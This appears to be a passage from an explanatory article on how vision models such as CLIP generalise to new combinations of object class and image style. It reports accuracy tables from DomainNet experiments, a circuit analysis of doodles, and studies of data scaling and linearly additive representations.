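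The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. The model in the last row was trained on the high-diversity mixture plus images of the 15 test classes in the test style, to show how well it does when the combinations are not new.

| Training data | Sketches | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% |
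| Other styles | 30.1% | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% |
| Partial exposure, low diversity | 19.2% | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% |
| Partial exposure, high diversity | 28.1% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| High diversity with test classes | 44.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% |

Training on other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points on sketches and 7.1 on clip art, but it hardly helped on infographics and did not help on paintings. Paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, so the model may already learn from photographs most of what it could learn from the other styles.

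The choice of styles also mattered. Clip art and paintings helped most on sketches, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered accuracy. Adding sketches helped most with recognising clip art. The team added the styles one after another, so each style's measured contribution depends partly on the order.

Even models trained on the diverse mixtures scored at least 14 points lower on sketches than the model trained on sketches of the test classes. When Kempf and colleagues added the missing images in steps, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and peaked only when all of them were included. For doodles, however, accuracy rose fastest at the start.

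Mixing styles helped less with larger image collections. When CC3M or CC12M, two sets of captioned web images, replaced ImageNet-Captions, adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by only 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. CC12M already contains many sketches and clip-art images, and a model trained on it without the extra styles scored 48.3% on the test sketches. Adding a few more styles to a large web collection may therefore bring little gain.

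### Why partial exposure can hurt

Adding sketches of 330 classes to the diverse mixture lowered accuracy on the other 15 from 30.1% to 28.1%. That drop is not much larger than the variation between training runs, and accuracy on clip art and paintings hardly changed. Even the safest conclusion, that the added sketches did not help CLIP, is surprising.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that models use an image's style as a shortcut for ruling out classes. Every sketch in the training data belongs to one of the 330 classes, which do not include lions, so a model can learn that a sketch is never a lion. Suppose the outline of an animal makes "lion" four times as likely as "tiger", but the model has learned to make "lion" ten times less likely whenever the picture is a sketch. "Tiger" then becomes 2.5 times as likely as "lion", so the model answers wrongly. Adding X-rays from a second hospital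 can cause a similar problem, because a network can learn to link a scanner to a disease.

To test this explanation, the team replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with ImageNet-Sketch sketches of classes that do not overlap with DomainNet's. The model could still associate sketches with the classes it had seen sketched, but those classes were no longer among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with high diversity and from 19.2% to 27.1% with low diversity. Sketches of unrelated objects evidently taught the model something useful about sketches in general.

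The replacement also changed where the sketches came from and which objects they showed. Kempf and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment, keeping the ImageNet-Sketch images and gradually removing the DomainNet ones. Accuracy rose at almost every step, which makes the shortcut explanation more convincing.

This remedy works only if the sketched classes are not among the classifier's possible answers. If a classifier has to recognise both lions and tigers in sketches, the most direct alternative is to collect sketches of both.

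### CLIP compared with supervised classifiers

The team also trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the same mixtures, with class labels instead of captions.

| Training data | Sketches, CLIP | Sketches, classifier | Clip art, CLIP | Clip art, classifier | Paintings, CLIP | Paintings, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 34.1% | 32.6% |
| Other styles | 30.1% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 30.8% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
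| Partial exposure, high diversity | 28.1% | 22.2% | 27.6% | 25.0% | 34.6% | 28.6% |

Partial exposure lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 5 to 7 points on all three styles, much more than it lowered CLIP's. On sketches, switching to classes outside the answer list raised the classifier's accuracy from 22.2% to 30.1%. These results are stronger evidence of harm than CLIP's small drop.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalises better overall than the classifiers and suggest that its richer captions may be the reason. But when the test style was entirely new, the classifiers beat CLIP on every style except sketches. The two kinds of model also had different training schedules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

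### The failure on Quickdraw

After training on the high-diversity mixture, CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of doodles (DomainNet's "Quickdraw" images) from the classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the 15 test classes, whose doodles were left out of training. Guessing among 345 classes would give about 0.3%. Accuracy on the test doodles rose to 51.5% when the training data included doodles of the same classes, so they are not unusually hard.

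The captions were one possible cause. DomainNet has none, so Kempf and colleagues wrote them from templates. Half the templates named the style ("a doodle of a lion") and half used a neutral word such as "image". CLIP could match doodles to the word "doodle" and keep their vectors apart from those of other pictures. Using only neutral captions brought the vectors closer together, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

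The researchers then looked inside the image network. For each class in each style, they estimated how much the class score would change if they set a neuron's activation to zero. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and connected each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. They called the resulting network of connections a circuit. For two sets of important neurons $A$ and $B$, such as those for photographs and doodles of lions, one measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

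$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If each set has 10 neurons and they share 4, there are 16 different neurons in total, so the index is 4/16, or 0.25. A second measure also compares the connections between the neurons. On this measure, the circuits for doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with 0.273 for sketches and 0.281 for clip art. Doodles also shared the fewest important neurons with other styles.

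Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned a largely separate circuit for processing doodles. Such a circuit can recognise a doodle of a tiger after training on tiger doodles, but it can't use what the rest of the network learned from photographs of lions to recognise a doodle of a lion. The explanation fits the results, but the evidence is a correlation across six styles. Nobody has yet forced the network to share more of its circuits between styles and checked whether accuracy on doodles improves.

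A separate analysis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a vector into features a person can often interpret. In models trained on CC12M, adding other styles raised the share of important features that clip art had in common with other styles by 7.1 percentage points. For sketches, the share rose by 4.1 points.

### More images or more combinations

The style-mixture experiment held the number of images roughly constant, whereas Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied both the number of images and the number of combinations. They used simple datasets, such as coloured digits and rendered shapes, in which each image has two labelled properties. If each property has $n$ values, there are $n^2$ combinations. Training includes $k$ combinations for each value, or $nk$ in total, and the test uses the rest. With 10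 colours, 10 shapes and $k=3$, a network trains on 30 combinations and is tested on the other 70.

With three values per property and two training combinations per value, ResNet-50 networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% on new ones. When the team reduced $k$ to 1 and trained on up to four times as many images, accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

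That test was bound to be unfavourable to adding images, because when $k$ is 1, each shape appears in only one colour. A network can then identify every shape in the training set from its colour, and more images of the same combinations do not separate shape from colour. Friedman and Chowers got a similar result with a less extreme shift.

Adding combinations was much more effective. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was near chance. Accuracy reached 60 to 80% when training covered 25 to 75% of them, and exceeded 90% on most datasets at higher coverage. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

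As training covers more combinations, the ones left out also tend to be more like those included. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, separated these effects by fixing both the number of images and the number of combinations. For example, if the test images show small blue cubes, training images of large blue cubes, small red cubes and small blue spheres each share two properties with them. The test is harder if no training image shares more than one property with the test images.

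Across more than 5,000 training runs on six datasets, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared properties. No model generalised properly when the test images had a property value that never appeared in training. For a developer who can't collect every combination, it therefore matters which ones are missing as well as how many.

Network design also mattered. Camposampiero and colleagues built a network that keeps its features for different properties separate, and it was 23.43% more accurate than standard networks. It needed only 16% more parameters, whereas a separate network for each property needed 600% more. Madan and colleagues had also found that separate networks did better on new combinations of category and viewpoint.

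Similar evidence comes from image generators, although generating a picture is a different task from classifying one. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simple computer-drawn shapes. Models trained on many combinations of properties, with few images of each, did better on new combinations than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not noticeably help the models draw sizes, positions, angles or numbers of objects outside the training range.

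*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested simulated driving policies rather than image classifiers. Adding night-time driving to a policy's training on rural roads in summer daylight lowered its success rate in the original conditions from 100% to 98.3%, but raised it from 60.6% to 70.1% on urban roads in daylight. The success rate also rose in several other new conditions and fell slightly in some.

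### Features that add together

Varied combinations may help by encouraging a network to represent each property separately. Uselis and colleagues call an image's vector linearly factored if it is the sum of one vector for each property. If class and style combined in this way, a model could work out the vector for a sketch of a dog from the other three combinations in the opening example:

$$f(\text{dog sketch}) = f(\text{dog photo}) + f(\text{cat sketch}) - f(\text{cat photo})$$

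In an invented example, each image has a vector whose first number represents the animal and whose second represents the style. The dog photograph has the vector (5, 1), the cat sketch (2, 4) and the cat photograph (2, 1). Adding the first two vectors and subtracting the third gives (5, 4) for the dog sketch. A classifier that uses only the first number will label the sketch correctly, because that number is the same as in the dog photograph.

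The 2025 paper proves that two training combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every new combination right, if the vectors are perfectly additive and those for different values are as independent of one another as possible. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch came close to this additive structure only when training covered more than about three-quarters of the combinations. Two combinations per value may therefore be enough only once a network has suitable features, and learning those features may take many more.

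Pretrained models have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues used frozen CLIP and DINOv2 networks to estimate the vector for each property value from two combinations, then classified the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model scored above 90% on at least one property, but none was perfect throughout. CLIP did better on colour and DINOv2 on shape. The pretrained networks beat those trained from scratch, though they improved when the final classifier trained on more combinations.

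Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that an additive structure in the image vectors is necessary, as well as useful, for generalising to new combinations. They require a linear classifier to recognise every combination correctly and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. For properties with two values each, they prove that each image vector must then be a sum of separate parts, one for each property. Changes in different properties must also move the vectors at right angles, so that changing the colour does not affect the evidence for shape.

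Requiring identical probabilities is a strict condition, which the paper describes as an idealisation. A real model could label new combinations correctly without meeting it exactly. The vectors were only partly additive in tests of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a relative of CLIP with a different loss), and models whose vectors were more additive tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations.

### New pairs of objects in web images

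CLIP handles some new combinations well. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested it on photographs whose objects had each appeared in the pretraining data, but never all together. CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when finding the right photograph for a caption, and slightly worse when finding the right caption for a photograph.

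The main predictor of success was how often the individual objects had appeared in pretraining. For objects with frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_n$, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = (f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n)^{1/n}$$

If one object appears in 10,000 training images and another in 100, the geometric mean is 1,000, well below the ordinary average of 5,050. A rare object therefore lowers the predicted accuracy considerably, even when it appears with a very common one. The researchers recommend balancing how often each object appears in the training data.

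This is an easier test than recognising a dog in a new style. Two objects side by side usually look much as they do apart, whereas a sketch changes the appearance of the whole dog. A photograph also counted as new if its objects had never all appeared together, even if every pair of them had. CLIP can sometimes find the right photograph by recognising only one of the objects. Wiedemer and colleagues expect the result to extend to combinations such as shape and texture, but they did not test this.
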